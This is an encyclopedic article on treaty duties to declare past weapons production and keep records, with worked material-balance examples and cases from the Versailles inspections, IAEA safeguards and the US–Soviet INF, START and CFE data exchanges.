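# Treaty requirements to declare and keep records of past weapons production

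## What a historical declaration is and how it can be checked

A historical declaration is a state's formal account, made under an international agreement, of the weapons it has produced, acquired, used, transferred or destroyed. A state usually submits one when it joins a disarmament treaty, or after a war, when the victors or the United Nations demand it. Requirements to make these declarations go back to the peace settlement of 1919. They have since covered poison gas, biological weapons, missiles, and the plutonium and highly enriched uranium used in nuclear bombs.

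Governments ask for this history because a ban on production covers only what happens after it takes effect. A state may close its weapons factories, admit inspectors to all of them and follow every rule from then on, while still hiding a stock from earlier years. Fetter (1993), in *Nuclear Archaeology*, asked whether a government entering the nuclear inspection system might keep back enough material for a dozen bombs "just in case", and whether the fear of such a reserve would delay disarmament elsewhere. That fear can delay disarmament even if the state has kept nothing.

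### Three separate duties

A treaty can require a state to declare its past weapons production, declare what it holds now, and keep its original records. Treaties often impose only one of these requirements.

A baseline declaration lists what a state holds on a given date, and the parties count later changes from it. It can be very short. *Verifying Baseline Declarations of Nuclear Warheads and Materials*, a 2014 report from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, suggests that nuclear-armed states could begin with three totals, for warheads, highly enriched uranium and separated plutonium, and add detail as other governments wanted more assurance.

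A historical declaration requires more than a baseline declaration because the state must explain how its stock reached its current size. Inspectors can then check the stock against an expected figure. *Nuclear archaeology to assess fissile-material inventories for nuclear safety and security* (Göttsche, 2024) describes the method, which is to calculate from past production and removals how much material a state should have, then compare that with the material it can show. A baseline declaration alone doesn't allow this comparison. An agreement may also set a cut-off date and require no account of earlier activity, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does for production before 1 January 1946. A cut-off avoids searches of very old archives but leaves a gap in the calculation.

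The retention duty is an obligation to keep the original records for a stated time so that inspectors can examine them later. It is easy to neglect because nobody may want to read the records yet when a treaty enters into force. Reistad, Glaser and colleagues (2022), in *Document-Based Nuclear Archaeology*, examined the archive of a Norwegian research reactor that ran from 1966 to 2018 and report that no regulation specified how long such records had to last. The handwritten logbooks had survived. The instruments had also recorded their readings on paper rolls, using roughly 700 metres of paper in a typical year. About 75 of these rolls remained, on shelves with a label saying to discard them after five years.

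### Correctness and completeness

A declaration is correct if what it lists is true, and complete if it lists everything it should. Suppose a state declares 100 artillery shells at one depot, and inspectors count 100 there. The declaration is correct. But if the state has another 50 shells at a depot it left off the list, the declaration is incomplete, and anyone who relies on it will underestimate the stockpile.

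A declaration's correctness is easier to establish than its completeness because the declaration lists the sites and quantities to check. To establish completeness, inspectors would have to show that nothing undeclared exists anywhere in the country, and finding empty buildings, however many, does not fully prove that. Some treaties allow a party that suspects another to request a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to any site, but the requesting party still has to know which site to name.

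For decades the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear programmes, mostly did not check whether states' declarations were complete. Richard Hooper, who managed the reform of its inspection system in the 1990s, wrote in an article for the IAEA (2003) that inspectors used to check that a state's first report was correct, then move on to routine accounting on the tacit assumption that it was also complete. They began to test that assumption in 1991. They check whether uranium output and imports match what the declared plants would have consumed, whether equipment bought abroad suits the declared programme or a larger one, and whether closed plants are in the condition the state reported.

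Hooper thought that none of this could work without a high level of cooperation, beyond what the law requires. In Hooper's view, a state must hand over any existing operating records relevant to its present declaration, but inspectors may also need access to people and places that the state has no duty to provide. Göttsche sees an even weaker legal duty, writing that states have no obligation to provide details of the past. If that is right, even handing over records is voluntary, and a state that stops cooperating halfway may leave inspectors with doubts but no breach to cite.

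*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) makes the same division for AI agreements. It separates verifying that declared uses of large collections of AI chips follow the rules from verifying that there are no undeclared uses. To show that there are no undeclared uses, inspectors would have to account for all the computing at known data centres and rule out hidden ones.

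### The material balance

Inspectors bring the parts of a history together in a material balance, the sum that compares what a state made or acquired with what it used, transferred, destroyed and still holds:

Expected remainder = made + acquired − used − transferred − destroyed

Inspectors then compare the expected remainder with the stock they can find. If the stock is smaller than expected, either some material is hidden or a figure in the account is wrong.

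The IAEA safeguards glossary (2022) defines "material unaccounted for" at a nuclear plant as the stock at the start of a period, plus increases, minus decreases, minus the stock measured at the end. If a plant handles only countable objects, such as sealed fuel assemblies, the result should be zero, and anything else calls for an investigation. If it handles powders, liquids or gases, the agency expects a nonzero result even from an honest operator, because every measurement has an error and bulk material is hard to follow through a process.

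An invented example shows how much room that leaves. A state once made a chemical weapons agent. It bought none abroad, gave none away and now declares that it has none left. According to its account it made 1,000 tonnes, give or take 20. It used 700 tonnes in a war, give or take 35, since nobody kept careful count at the front. It destroyed the other 290 tonnes or so, give or take 3, on a proper weighbridge. The remainder is:

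1,000 − 700 − 290 = 10 tonnes

If the three errors are independent of one another, the margin on that remainder is the square root of the sum of their squares:

√(20² + 35² + 3²) = √1,634 ≈ 40 tonnes

The balance is therefore 10 tonnes, give or take 40, which is consistent with a true remainder of either zero or 45 tonnes. (The range extends below zero because a state's records can easily show more used than made, even though no state can use more than it made.) A state that holds nothing may be telling the truth and still be unable to prove it, because a state hiding 45 tonnes could submit the same figures.

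Measuring the destruction more carefully would hardly reduce the margin of error. Even if the 290 tonnes were exact, the margin would still be about 40 tonnes, whereas halving the error on wartime use would cut it to about 27. The margin depends mostly on the worst-recorded entry, which in a real programme may well be use, loss or waste. The IAEA's table of expected errors for closing a material balance allows 1 percent at a plant that separates plutonium and 25 percent at a separate waste store. The 3-tonne margin on destruction also assumes that a reliable observer was present. If a state destroyed its stock unilaterally, with no inspectors present, even the 290-tonne figure would have to be reconstructed from physical remains and documents.

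Treating the three errors as independent is also optimistic, because a state that wants to hide a stock will shade every entry in the direction that hides it. The IAEA lists the two obvious methods, understating what came in and overstating what went out. If all three errors push in the same direction, the margin is 58 tonnes. Göttsche warns in particular about exaggerated losses, because a state can report its production accurately and still conceal weapons material by overstating how much of it went to waste.

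These problems are worse for large programmes. An error of 1 percent on 10 tonnes of plutonium is 100 kilograms, and the IAEA treats 8 kilograms as the approximate amount from which it cannot rule out that someone could make a bomb. A large programme with excellent records may therefore leave a dozen bombs' worth of plutonium in doubt, even if none of that plutonium ever existed. Göttsche says it is unclear whether the material missing from one country's accounts ever existed, since an old overestimate of production leaves the same gap as a theft.

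A balance can add up even when the total it relies on is false. In the United Nations' *Letter dated 27 January 1999* (1999), the inspectors in Iraq cautioned that their balances often relied on totals that Iraq itself had declared. They were still asking for records that the government said it no longer had.

### Evidence for testing an account

Narrowing the margins, or finding out whether the total was ever true, takes evidence from outside the declaration. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, sorts the IAEA's information by origin into what the state provides, what inspectors gather themselves, and everything else, including news reports and tips from other governments. Krawec credits the system's success to constant comparison among them. For a history of weapons production the useful kinds are:

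- Operating records, which are the logs, receipts and accounts that staff wrote at a plant while it was running, as opposed to summaries written later for inspectors. From a reactor's records of its heat output and fuel movements, a physicist can calculate how much plutonium it made.
- Suppliers' records. Fetter proposes comparing a plant's declared output with purchases of uranium, fuel manufacture and the consumption of electricity. Where the seller was foreign, a copy of the invoice may lie in a filing cabinet that the state cannot reach.
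- Physical samples. Neutrons in a working reactor turn a few atoms of its permanent parts into long-lived radioactive ones. By measuring these, Fetter estimated, inspectors could check total plutonium production to within about 10 percent, given good information on the reactor's design and operation. They could not tell from the sample whether some of the neutrons had gone into making tritium, another bomb ingredient.
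- Interviews with the people who ran the programme. They can explain entries that no outsider would understand, and their accounts may contradict one another. They may also lie well.
- Defectors and whistleblowers, who can lead inspectors to a site or a stock that appears on no list. Baker and colleagues, writing about staff at AI developers, note that this depends on how many people are in on the secret and how loyal they are.
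- Intelligence from other governments, such as intercepted messages. It needs no consent from the state under inspection, but third parties have difficulty checking it, and the government that supplies it may have its own reasons for the accusation.

Records and samples are most useful for checking quantities at known plants, so they mostly help inspectors judge whether a declaration is correct. To judge whether it is complete, inspectors rely more on defectors and intelligence, and the quality of that evidence depends largely on luck.

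### Why some records are hard to forge

A state can falsify any record. Fetter describes how a government that had secretly separated plutonium could write a false history in which the reactor reached its present condition without ever being refuelled, and then hide the spent fuel. A government that had made bomb-grade uranium could claim it had instead made a larger amount of reactor fuel, one that would have required the same raw uranium and enrichment effort. Fetter thought people who knew the plant intimately could make such a story consistent, though not easily.

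Forging production records is much harder when the genuine records were written at the time of the events, by many people, and overlap with sources that the state does not control. Someone who forges a logbook twenty years later has to imitate several shifts of operators and match the readings of every instrument that was running, without knowing which foreign invoice or soil sample an inspector will compare with it.

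Reistad and colleagues tried out part of this comparison at the Norwegian reactor, using records from one week in early 2010 to find the hours when the reactor was on. They had a paper trace of the water temperature entering and leaving the core, and a digital file of the current in radiation detectors around the tank. These sensors measure unrelated physical quantities, and the operators had also copied readings into the logbook by hand at least once an hour. For 6 February, the researchers could compare the paper and digital traces through six shutdowns, and they put the day's output at 67.1 percent of the maximum. They concluded that information of this kind is difficult to fake. However, this was a cooperative exercise at a civilian reactor whose operators had nothing to hide, and the researchers would have struggled to interpret some of the entries without help from a long-serving member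 of staff.

Laboratory tests can expose some forgeries. Some ink ingredients were sold only in certain years, and equipment can detect the impressions a pen left on the pages underneath. Fetter also hoped to date the paper from its fibres. Reistad and colleagues are more doubtful, because paper is hard to date over a few decades and a forger may have old blank stock.

Computer files are a weaker form of evidence, since anyone with access can alter them without leaving a trace. Reistad and colleagues demonstrate a remedy using a cryptographic hash, a short string of characters computed from a file. Any change to the file produces a different hash. They published the hash of the reactor's file covering that week in 2010, so anyone can now confirm that the file has not changed since the researchers opened it in July 2021. The hash cannot show whether the file was changed in the eleven years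 before that, so operators who want their files to count as evidence later have to publish or deposit the hashes while the plant is still running.

A state with something to hide may not bother to forge records. As Reistad and colleagues remark, it could simply claim that the records are lost or destroyed, and the claim might even be true. If the state was required to keep the records when they were lost, the loss is itself a breach, which inspectors can report without first proving that any weapons remain.

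## Early duties to open and keep records, 1919 to 1972

The Treaty of Versailles, which Germany signed in June 1919 after losing the First World War, cut the German army to 100,000 men and banned Germany from having tanks, submarines, military aircraft and poison gas. It also required Germany to report on its weapons to inspectors from the victorious countries. Most of that reporting amounted to a baseline declaration, but one article also covered the war years.

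### What Germany had to disclose

Article 172 of the Treaty of Versailles gave Germany three months to explain how it had made its wartime explosives and poison gases. *Disarmament in Perspective* (Burns and Urquidi, 1968), a study for the US arms control agency, quotes the requirement to disclose "the nature and mode of manufacture" of every such substance that Germany had used in the war or prepared for use, which included gases that never reached the front. The article did not require Germany to declare quantities, so a complete answer would have taught the Allies how to make every German gas without telling them how many tonnes Germany had produced or where any remaining stocks were.

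The inspection articles of the Treaty of Versailles, reprinted with notes in the U.S. State Department's *Inter-Allied Commissions of Control*, dealt with stocks and factories. Under Article 203, Allied commissions for the army, the navy and the air force supervised every disarmament clause that had a deadline. Article 208 required Germany to tell the military commission where its munitions depots were, what guns its remaining fortresses held, and where its arms factories were and what they were doing. Germany also had to hand over warship designs and a list of its aircraft, including those still on order. Article 205 let inspectors go anywhere in Germany as often as they wished, and Article 206 required a German representative to obtain whatever documents they needed. Under Article 207, Germany had to pay the commissions' costs, which came to about 21.8 million gold marks for the military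 commission.

The broadest power came from one sentence of Article 208, which obliged Germany to supply any information and documents that the commission "may deem necessary". None of these articles mentions wartime production totals or an inventory for the day of the armistice in November 1918. The Allies later demanded papers on both, presumably under that sentence. The articles also did not require Germany to preserve its files.

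### The commission at work, 1920 to 1927

The Inter-Allied Military Commission of Control, under the French general Charles Nollet, had 337 officers and about 700 other ranks. It could not start work until the treaty took effect in January 1920, more than a year after the armistice. By then hundreds of thousands of weapons had passed into civilian hands, and Germany said it had already destroyed others. No inspector had watched the destruction. According to Burns and Urquidi, the Allies argued for years, with Germany and among themselves, over how many weapons civilians held and how many Germany had destroyed.

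The inspectors also had to decide what "war material" meant. One of them, the British general J. H. Morgan, wondered whether it included a field kitchen, or an ingot of gun steel not yet bored or rifled. Factories made sporting rifles and army rifles on practically the same machines. Because the definition was so loose, a firm could leave a workshop off its list and argue that it didn't have to be included.

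Each inspector depended on a German liaison officer. Some of these officers stalled by saying they needed permission from above or by failing to turn up, which gave plant managers a reason to refuse entry. The naval commission's first report of 1920 called these officers "undoubtedly parties to the concealment of war material". One firm was building submarine conning towers, which it said were for a Dutch customer, and the Germans would not let the inspectors see the drawings. Crowds stoned Allied vehicles in two Bavarian towns in 1922. But Francis Bingham, the British general in charge of the armaments branch, thought the work had otherwise gone smoothly and gave the Germans some of the credit.

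Germany's account of its explosives and gases under Article 172 was due in April 1920. At the end of December, an Allied committee under Marshal Foch, the French commander, still listed it as missing. In May 1921 the Allies threatened to occupy the Ruhr, Germany's main industrial region, over both unpaid reparations and the disarmament defaults. By August the committee could report that Germany had disclosed the information. Unlike a production figure, a description of a chemical process can be tested by a chemist who follows it.

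Germany was slower to produce its statistics. In September 1922 the Allies named five remaining defaults, one of which was Germany's failure to say what war material it had held at the armistice. France and Belgium occupied the Ruhr in January 1923, and Germany refused to work with their officers. The inspectors made three visits that year. In September 1924 they began a general inspection, making almost 800 visits in six weeks. The list of violations that the Allies delivered in June 1925 still included Germany's failure to provide documents on weapons stocks and production.

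By November 1925, Foch's committee saw only three remaining disagreements, over the general staff, the police and secret military associations. The missing papers were no longer in dispute, although Burns and Urquidi conclude that Germany never supplied enough of them to establish what it had originally held. The Allies wanted to finish, and they withdrew the commission on 31 January 1927 before settling a dispute over fortifications. *Momentous Transition*, a report in the American magazine Time on the handover to the League of Nations, quoted Foch's announcement that Germany had fully complied and added, "That is not true." The magazine nevertheless thought Germany had disarmed enough for France to be safe.

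### What Germany had hidden

Allied engineers found about twice as many arms plants as the German authorities had reported. The unreported plants were hard to hide because factories are large and the inspectors could travel anywhere. By 1924 inspectors had visited nearly 7,000 factories.

Rifles were easier to conceal. On 26 February 1927, less than four weeks after the commission left, General Wilhelm Heye told the German cabinet that the army controlled an illegal stock of about 350,000 rifles, 12,000 machine guns and 675 artillery pieces. The treaty allowed Germany's ten divisions a total of 102,000 rifles and carbines and about 1,900 machine guns, so the army had hidden more than three times its quota of rifles and six times its quota of machine guns. The navy had kept 3,675 sea mines when inspectors had authorised 1,065. It had also taken 99 guns off surplus warships, scrapped ten and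 stored the rest.

Firms protected their technical knowledge by moving it abroad. In 1922 the arms maker Krupp set up a Dutch front company and staffed it with its own naval designers from Kiel, who continued to work on submarines and torpedoes. German officials maintained that private work in another country broke no rule, and Burns and Urquidi think they may have been right about the letter of the treaty. The army's chief, Hans von Seeckt, wrote in 1922 that ministers must have no official knowledge of the army's dealings with the Soviet Union, but the leading members of each cabinet knew roughly what was going on. Such an arrangement allows a government to sign a false declaration that some of its members believe is true.

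Historians nevertheless rate the commission fairly well. Burns and Urquidi, drawing on captured German documents, find that it missed no significant violation, though they acknowledge that people who break treaties may not record it. Their finding is compatible with the size of the rifle stocks, since inspectors can know that an army is hiding rifles without knowing how many. They also judge that the Allies largely achieved their aim. Heye's hidden army had no tanks, pilots or heavy artillery, and only enough ammunition for about one day of battle.

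The Allies needed a material balance to estimate the number, but they could never complete one. Nollet said that by 1923 they had destroyed more equipment than Germany owned when the war began. Burns and Urquidi question the value of such lists of destroyed weapons if nobody can compare them with the amounts manufactured. Even Heye's figures do not separate weapons left over from the war from those Germany had made or imported since.

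*German Disarmament After World War I*, by the historian Richard Shuster, describes inspections that were effective at first but became less so as the Allies' aims diverged. The record on disclosure fits this pattern, since Germany described its chemical processes after a joint ultimatum, but the demand for armistice statistics faded once Britain and France disagreed about how hard to press.

After 1927 the Allies relied on attachés and spies, who found violations about as well as the inspectors had. In 1930 the British general staff reported that the German defence ministry's telephone directory contained a general staff section that the official army list omitted. But when France wanted to bring its evidence of German rearmament before the League in 1933, the British foreign secretary, John Simon, objected that Britain's own information came from secret sources and could not serve as public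 proof. Simon also had diplomatic reasons for delay, but a document that Germany had been forced to hand over would not have raised the problem of secret sources.

### The nuclear record system of 1972

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, states without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and agreed to inspection by the IAEA. The agency negotiates the details with each state from a standard text, *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), known as INFCIRC/153. The IAEA first issued it in May 1971 and reprinted it with corrections the next year. The text covers all nuclear material in a state's peaceful activities, solely to verify that none of it goes into weapons.

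A state begins by sending the agency an initial report, which lists its nuclear material as it stands at the end of the month in which the agreement takes effect. After that each plant keeps two sets of records. The accounting records show every receipt, shipment and other change, along with the measurements of what is on hand. The operating records show where those numbers came from. The United States applies the same system at some of its civil plants, and the Code of Federal Regulations (2011) spells out what the operating records must contain:

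- the calibration of tanks and instruments, the results of sampling, and estimates of random and systematic error
- the steps that staff took to prepare and carry out each physical inventory, which is a measurement of everything actually present
- what staff did to find the size and cause of any accidental or unmeasured loss.

Operators must keep these records for "at least five years" under the American rule, and INFCIRC/153 sets the same minimum.

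The state uses the accounting records to prepare three kinds of report: one on changes in the inventory, one listing what a physical inventory found, and one on the material balance. The IAEA's *Report Forms and Explanations for Their Use* (2001) supplies the forms. The American rules let an operator base a report on the data available and correct the figures later, so a revised number is not in itself a sign of cheating.

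Suppose a plant starts the year with 500 kilograms of uranium, receives 200 and ships 180. Its ledger should show 520 kilograms, but the staff measure everything on site and find 517. Inspectors compare the state's report with the plant's ledger and take their own measurements. They need the calibration and sampling data to judge whether the missing 3 kilograms could be measurement error, so the retention duty covers operating records as well as the ledger. The measured 517 kilograms then becomes the opening figure for the next period.

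Now suppose the state had hidden another 30 kilograms before the agreement took effect. The opening figure would still be 500 kilograms, and every later calculation would give the same result. Even accurate records from that day on can't reveal the 30 kilograms, because that material was never recorded. The initial report is a baseline declaration, and the state does not have to account for earlier production.

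The five-year minimum makes it harder to investigate past production later. An operator could lawfully throw away a 1972 logbook in 1977, while plutonium made in the same year would remain usable for thousands of years. When the IAEA began reconstructing past production in South Africa and North Korea in the 1990s, it needed records much older than five years.

### An imposed duty and an agreed one

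The victors of 1918 could draft Article 208 as broadly as they liked because Germany had no real say in it. They gained a right to any document from any year, a power the United Nations sought again in Iraq in 1991. But they could use it only while they were willing to threaten Germany together, and Germany had good reason to let compromising files disappear.

INFCIRC/153 gives inspectors a much narrower right, to see specified records about declared material. But these records are harder to forge, because operators know in advance what they must record and do so as part of running the plant, usually long before anyone suspects them. The duty is also easier for governments to accept, because it applies to every non-nuclear state in the treaty and implies no guilt.

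The weak point in both systems was the opening figure. The Allies demanded one from Germany but never obtained it in a form they could check. The IAEA received one from every state and, until the 1990s, mostly assumed that it was complete. This assumption was risky only where a state had already been producing material for years. A country with no nuclear industry when its agreement took effect had an opening inventory close to zero, and its records could cover the programme from the first delivery of uranium.

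## Data exchanges in US–Soviet and European arms treaties, 1987 to 2026

When the United States and the Soviet Union first exchanged detailed lists of their missiles in 1987, each had been building them for about three decades, and neither could assume that the other's initial count was complete. Their earlier agreements had mostly limited things that satellites could see. The Congressional Research Service report *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* (2011) describes how the SALT agreements of 1972 relied on each country to monitor the other with its own satellites, radars and listening posts. SALT II, signed in 1979, added a simple list of how many weapons each side had.

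Analysts can use satellites to count missile silos, which take a long time to build and never move. Missiles on trucks or in warehouses are much harder to count this way. The Soviet SS-20, a medium-range missile with three warheads, travelled by road, so verifying any ban on it required more than satellites.

### Listing every missile at every base

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed on 8 December 1987, banned ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The treaty gave the two countries three years to destroy the roughly 2,700 they had.

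Data exchanges under the 1987 INF Treaty began with a baseline declaration. The treaty's data annex, published by the Federation of American Scientists as *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Establishment of the Data Base*, gives the coordinates of each base, the number of missiles and launchers there, and a site diagram showing its boundary. Harahan (1993), in *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty*, the official history by the US inspection agency's historian, reports that both governments updated the figures on 1 June 1988, the day the treaty took effect. The Soviet Union declared 1,846 missiles and 825 launchers at 130 sites, and the United States declared 846 missiles and 289 launchers at 31 sites. The annex also gave the length, diameter and weight of each type of missile, stage by stage. Inspectors could look inside any building, vehicle or container large enough to hold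 a listed item.

For 60 days from 1 July 1988, each side checked the other's list. An American team of up to ten people announced its arrival 16 hours ahead but did not name the site it would inspect until at least four hours after landing. The Soviet escorts then had nine hours to get the team there, which left little time to empty a base. The base commander showed the inspectors a site diagram and told them how many items were present, and they had 24 hours to check. The first team, at an SS-20 base at Rechitsa in Byelorussia, finished in about eight hours. The American and Soviet team leaders signed two copies of a factual report in English and Russian, and each kept one.

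American teams inspected 129 Soviet sites in this way. Separate teams picked one missile of each type at random and measured it, so that later inspectors could recognise the type without relying on the declared dimensions. The inspectors recorded 7,681 of the 7,771 missiles, launchers and other items that the two governments had declared. Destruction had already begun in July, so the two totals did not have to match.

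The Soviet list contained mistakes. Hafemeister (2005), in *Presidential Report to the Congress*, reprints the INF findings of a March 1993 American compliance report. According to that report, the Soviet Union corrected some errors in its data in the summer of 1988, and inspectors found two SS-12 missiles at a base from which they should already have been removed. Hafemeister, a physicist who had worked on arms control for the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, attributed most of the problems to sloppiness.

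After the baseline, each government had to report every move and every planned destruction, and to reissue the whole list every six months. These reports went through dedicated centres in Washington and Moscow. Some disclosed the sender's own breaches. The treaty did not allow missiles to travel between ordinary sites while mounted on their launchers, but the Soviet Union notified the United States of nearly 200 such journeys. It changed the practice after the two sides discussed it.

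### Monitoring at the factory gate

The lists covered missiles that existed in 1988. To detect new ones, each country permanently posted up to 30 inspectors at one factory in the other country. The Americans lived at Votkinsk, a Russian town where the Soviet Union had assembled the SS-20. The Soviet inspectors went to Magna, Utah, where the Hercules company had made rocket motors for the American Pershing II. Both teams watched the factory gate day and night and could patrol the perimeter.

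Votkinsk was harder to monitor because it was still assembling missiles. It produced the SS-25, an intercontinental missile that the INF Treaty allowed. One stage of the SS-25 looked from the outside like a stage of the banned SS-20, so a closed canister leaving the plant could have held either missile. The Americans therefore installed an X-ray machine called Cargoscan to look inside the canisters. In March 1990 the Soviet side barred its use for ten days because it objected to how the Americans operated it, and the Americans changed their procedures.

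Counting at the gate lets inspectors determine the amount made, the first entry in a material balance, without relying on the state's accounts. But the count starts on the day the inspectors arrive and covers only one factory. The treaty also limited this monitoring to 13 years, so it ended in 2001.

### What START and New START added

The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), signed in 1991 and in force from December 1994 to December 2009, applied the same method to long-range missiles and bombers. Each party supplied a database, updated it every six months and reported changes between updates. Inspectors confirmed the initial data, made later visits at short notice, checked closed bases and could ask to see certain sites where they suspected banned activity. American monitors stayed at the Votkinsk missile plant to count mobile intercontinental missiles as they left.

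START also required every mobile missile to carry a unique identifier, in effect a serial number. An inspector who found a missile whose number was not on the declared list had found a violation, even without knowing how many missiles the country had. In the 1920s, by contrast, an Allied officer who found a crate of German rifles could not tell whether the Treaty of Versailles allowed them.

According to the treaty text on the website of Equipo Nizkor, a human rights organisation, START counted each missile as carrying the number of warheads that the database specified for its type. A missile could carry fewer warheads and still count at the full number.

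New START, signed in 2010 and in force from February 2011, replaced this rule with actual warhead counts. The two countries told each other how many warheads were on each deployed missile, which the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American advocacy group, calls a first for an arms control treaty. They also gave an identifier to every long-range bomber and every long-range missile, mobile or not. The Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* explains that inspectors could choose one missile at short notice and count its warheads. The host country could cover the warheads to protect design secrets, as long as inspectors could still clearly see how many there were.

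Under New START, each side could make 18 inspections a year. The two countries exchanged more than 1,700 notices in the treaty's first 11 months and more than 25,000 by its tenth year, according to *New START expires*, a report on the Uzbek website buzb.uz. But the treaty ended permanent monitoring at the Votkinsk missile plant. Russia instead had to give 48 hours' notice before a new solid-fuelled missile left Votkinsk, so the United States lost its independent count of missiles leaving the plant.

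The Moscow Treaty of 2002, signed between the two START agreements, required each country to have no more than 2,200 deployed strategic warheads on the last day of 2012. It had no agreed definition of a deployed strategic warhead and no inspections of its own. Each side declared the number it thought right, and the Congressional Research Service points out that neither could confirm the other's figure.

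### The recorded life of one missile

To see how the entries build up, suppose Russia assembles a mobile missile at Votkinsk in 1996, while START is in force, and numbers it 4071.

| Date | What happens | What Russia reports | What the United States can compare it with |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 1996 | The missile leaves the plant in its canister | A new missile, number 4071 | The monitors' log at the gate |
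| April 1996 | It reaches base A | One more missile at base A | Satellite images of the base |
| July 1996 | Russia reissues its database | 37 missiles at base A, including 4071 | The January figure plus all notices since |
| 1999 | American inspectors choose base A | The number present that day | The missiles themselves and their serial numbers |
| 2004 | The missile goes away for repair | One fewer at base A, one more at the repair plant | The next database, and visits to either site |
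| 2008 | Russia destroys it | The elimination of 4071 | What inspectors see at the elimination site |

START treated a canister as containing a missile from when it first left the plant until Russia launched the missile or removed it for elimination. Russia therefore could not take 4071 off the list by claiming that the canister was empty.

By 2008 the missile has a 12-year record that neither government can alter alone. If Russia later claimed that it had built only 36 missiles for base A, American officials could show the Russian notices, their own gate log and a report with two signatures. This arrangement serves much of the purpose of a duty to retain records. Under START, each notice went straight into the files of the country with the strongest interest in preserving it, whereas IAEA inspectors have to hope that a plant has kept its logbooks. The Congressional Research Service noted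 in 2011 that both countries still had their START data, and that it would remain useful for as long as they kept the same weapons in service.

### What the lists left out about the past

The INF Treaty, START and New START mainly required the parties to declare their current holdings, and none required a full historical declaration. For example, the Soviet Union had to list a missile built in 1985 if it still had the missile when the lists were drawn up, but it did not have to declare one it had already fired in a test, scrapped or given to an ally.

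The INF annex required the two countries to name their factories. In the Federation of American Scientists copy, the entry for the Hercules plant gives its coordinates to the second and lists a stock of zero missiles. The Soviet Union could learn from this where the United States had made the Pershing II's motors, but not how many it had made. Without a production total, neither side could work out a material balance for the years before the treaty, so the baseline had the same weakness as the opening inventory in an IAEA agreement.

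When American officials negotiated START, they worried that the Soviet Union might hide mobile missiles, because they did not know how many it had produced. The Congressional Research Service gives two reasons why this worry had faded by 2010. The United States had been counting and monitoring the missiles for 15 years, and any that the Soviet Union had hidden before START would by then be old and probably badly maintained. The second reason is stronger, because years of counting declared missiles reveal little about undeclared ones. However, it would not apply to hidden plutonium, which does not deteriorate as a rocket does.

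### The dispute over the SS-20

Senator Jesse Helms, a Republican who opposed the INF Treaty, made the first challenge to the Soviet figures before any inspector had left for Moscow. He argued that the Soviet Union had more SS-20s than it declared. According to *INF Treaty Safeguards Unprecedented* (Belcher, 1988), a Washington Times report, Helms cited classified data from the Pentagon's intelligence agency that he said allowed for up to 300 more missiles than the roughly 650 the Soviet Union declared. He asked why the State Department and the CIA accepted the Soviet number when the Pentagon's analysts did not, and suggested that someone had "cooked" the books.

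The government did not deny that the higher estimate existed. CIA Director William Webster confirmed in a letter that Helms's material was accurate in substance. *Ratifications of I.N.F. pact begin*, a newspaper report from January 1988, records his caveat that these data alone could not show whether the United States could monitor the treaty. Paul Nitze, Reagan's chief adviser on arms control, told the Senate that estimates varied and that the Soviet data fell "on the whole" within their range.

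Nitze also conceded that no inspection system could rule out a few hidden missiles in a country as large as the Soviet Union. The treaty's defenders argued that such missiles would lose military value over time because the treaty banned flight tests, so Soviet commanders would grow less and less sure that the missiles would work. They also argued that keeping the missiles would be a large political risk.

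Helms then proposed requiring Reagan to certify the Soviet SS-20 figures before the treaty could take effect. Voteview's database of congressional votes (*100th Congress > Senate > Vote 572*) shows that senators set this aside by 81 to 13 on 23 May 1988. Two days later, they voted 89 to 9 to reject another Helms amendment, which would have let either country withdraw if the other supplied false or misleading information. They approved the treaty by 93 to 5.

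The Soviet Union destroyed 654 SS-20s, finishing in May 1991. This matched its declaration, but the Americans could count only the missiles presented for destruction, so the total does not by itself refute the higher estimate. No hidden force of SS-20s has been found since. The Senate had settled the matter politically three years earlier by deciding that the uncertainty was acceptable.

### The missing SS-23s

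A change of government did expose a different omission. *The SS-23 Issue* (Hyde, 1990), a statement by a Republican congressman, recounts that the Soviet Union declared in October 1989 that it had finished destroying its shorter-range SS-23 missiles. In March 1990, a few months after the Berlin Wall fell, East Germany announced that it was destroying some SS-23s of its own. When the Americans asked about them, they learned that Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria also had the missile.

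The three countries had 72 SS-23s. The Soviet Union had declared and destroyed 239, so nearly a quarter of the 311 known SS-23s had never appeared in the INF data. Hyde complained that American intelligence on SS-23 production and deployment was "clearly deficient". Neither inspectors nor satellites had found the 72 missiles.

The Soviet Union replied that it had transferred the missiles before the treaty took effect, to countries that had not signed it. The United States answered that the treaty obliged each party to eliminate all of its missiles. In September 1991 the United States concluded that the Soviet Union had run an undisclosed programme of cooperation with its allies and had "negotiated in bad faith". Its legal finding was only that the Soviet Union had probably violated the treaty by failing to eliminate the re-entry vehicles, the parts that carry the warheads, from this programme.

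American negotiators had helped to create the gap. Hafemeister explains that they had not asked about such arrangements, partly because they did not want to discuss the Pershing I missiles that West Germany owned and controlled jointly with the United States. If the treaty had required a historical declaration that included transfers, the Soviet government would have had to list the 72 missiles or put a false figure in writing, which the United States could have called a plain breach. The American declaration would presumably have had to include West Germany as well, which may be why nobody proposed the requirement.

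The countries that held the missiles eventually destroyed them, and Bulgaria was the last to do so, in 2002. INF inspections had ended by then, so the United States had to rely on its own intelligence when it later accused Russia of building and deploying a new banned cruise missile, the 9M729. The Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* records that American officials raised the matter repeatedly from 2013 and that Russia denied any violation. The United States left the treaty in 2019.

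### Tanks east of the Urals

The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE), which 22 NATO and Warsaw Pact states signed on 19 November 1990, limited tanks, other armoured vehicles, artillery, combat aircraft and attack helicopters from the Atlantic to the Ural Mountains. On the day of signing, each state handed over a list of the weapons it had in that area and their locations.

The Soviet Union declared about 20,700 tanks. Less than two years earlier, the Warsaw Pact had reported roughly 41,600 Soviet tanks in Europe. In the intervening months, the Soviet army had moved more than 50,000 tanks, artillery pieces and armoured vehicles by rail to the far side of the Urals, where the limits did not apply.

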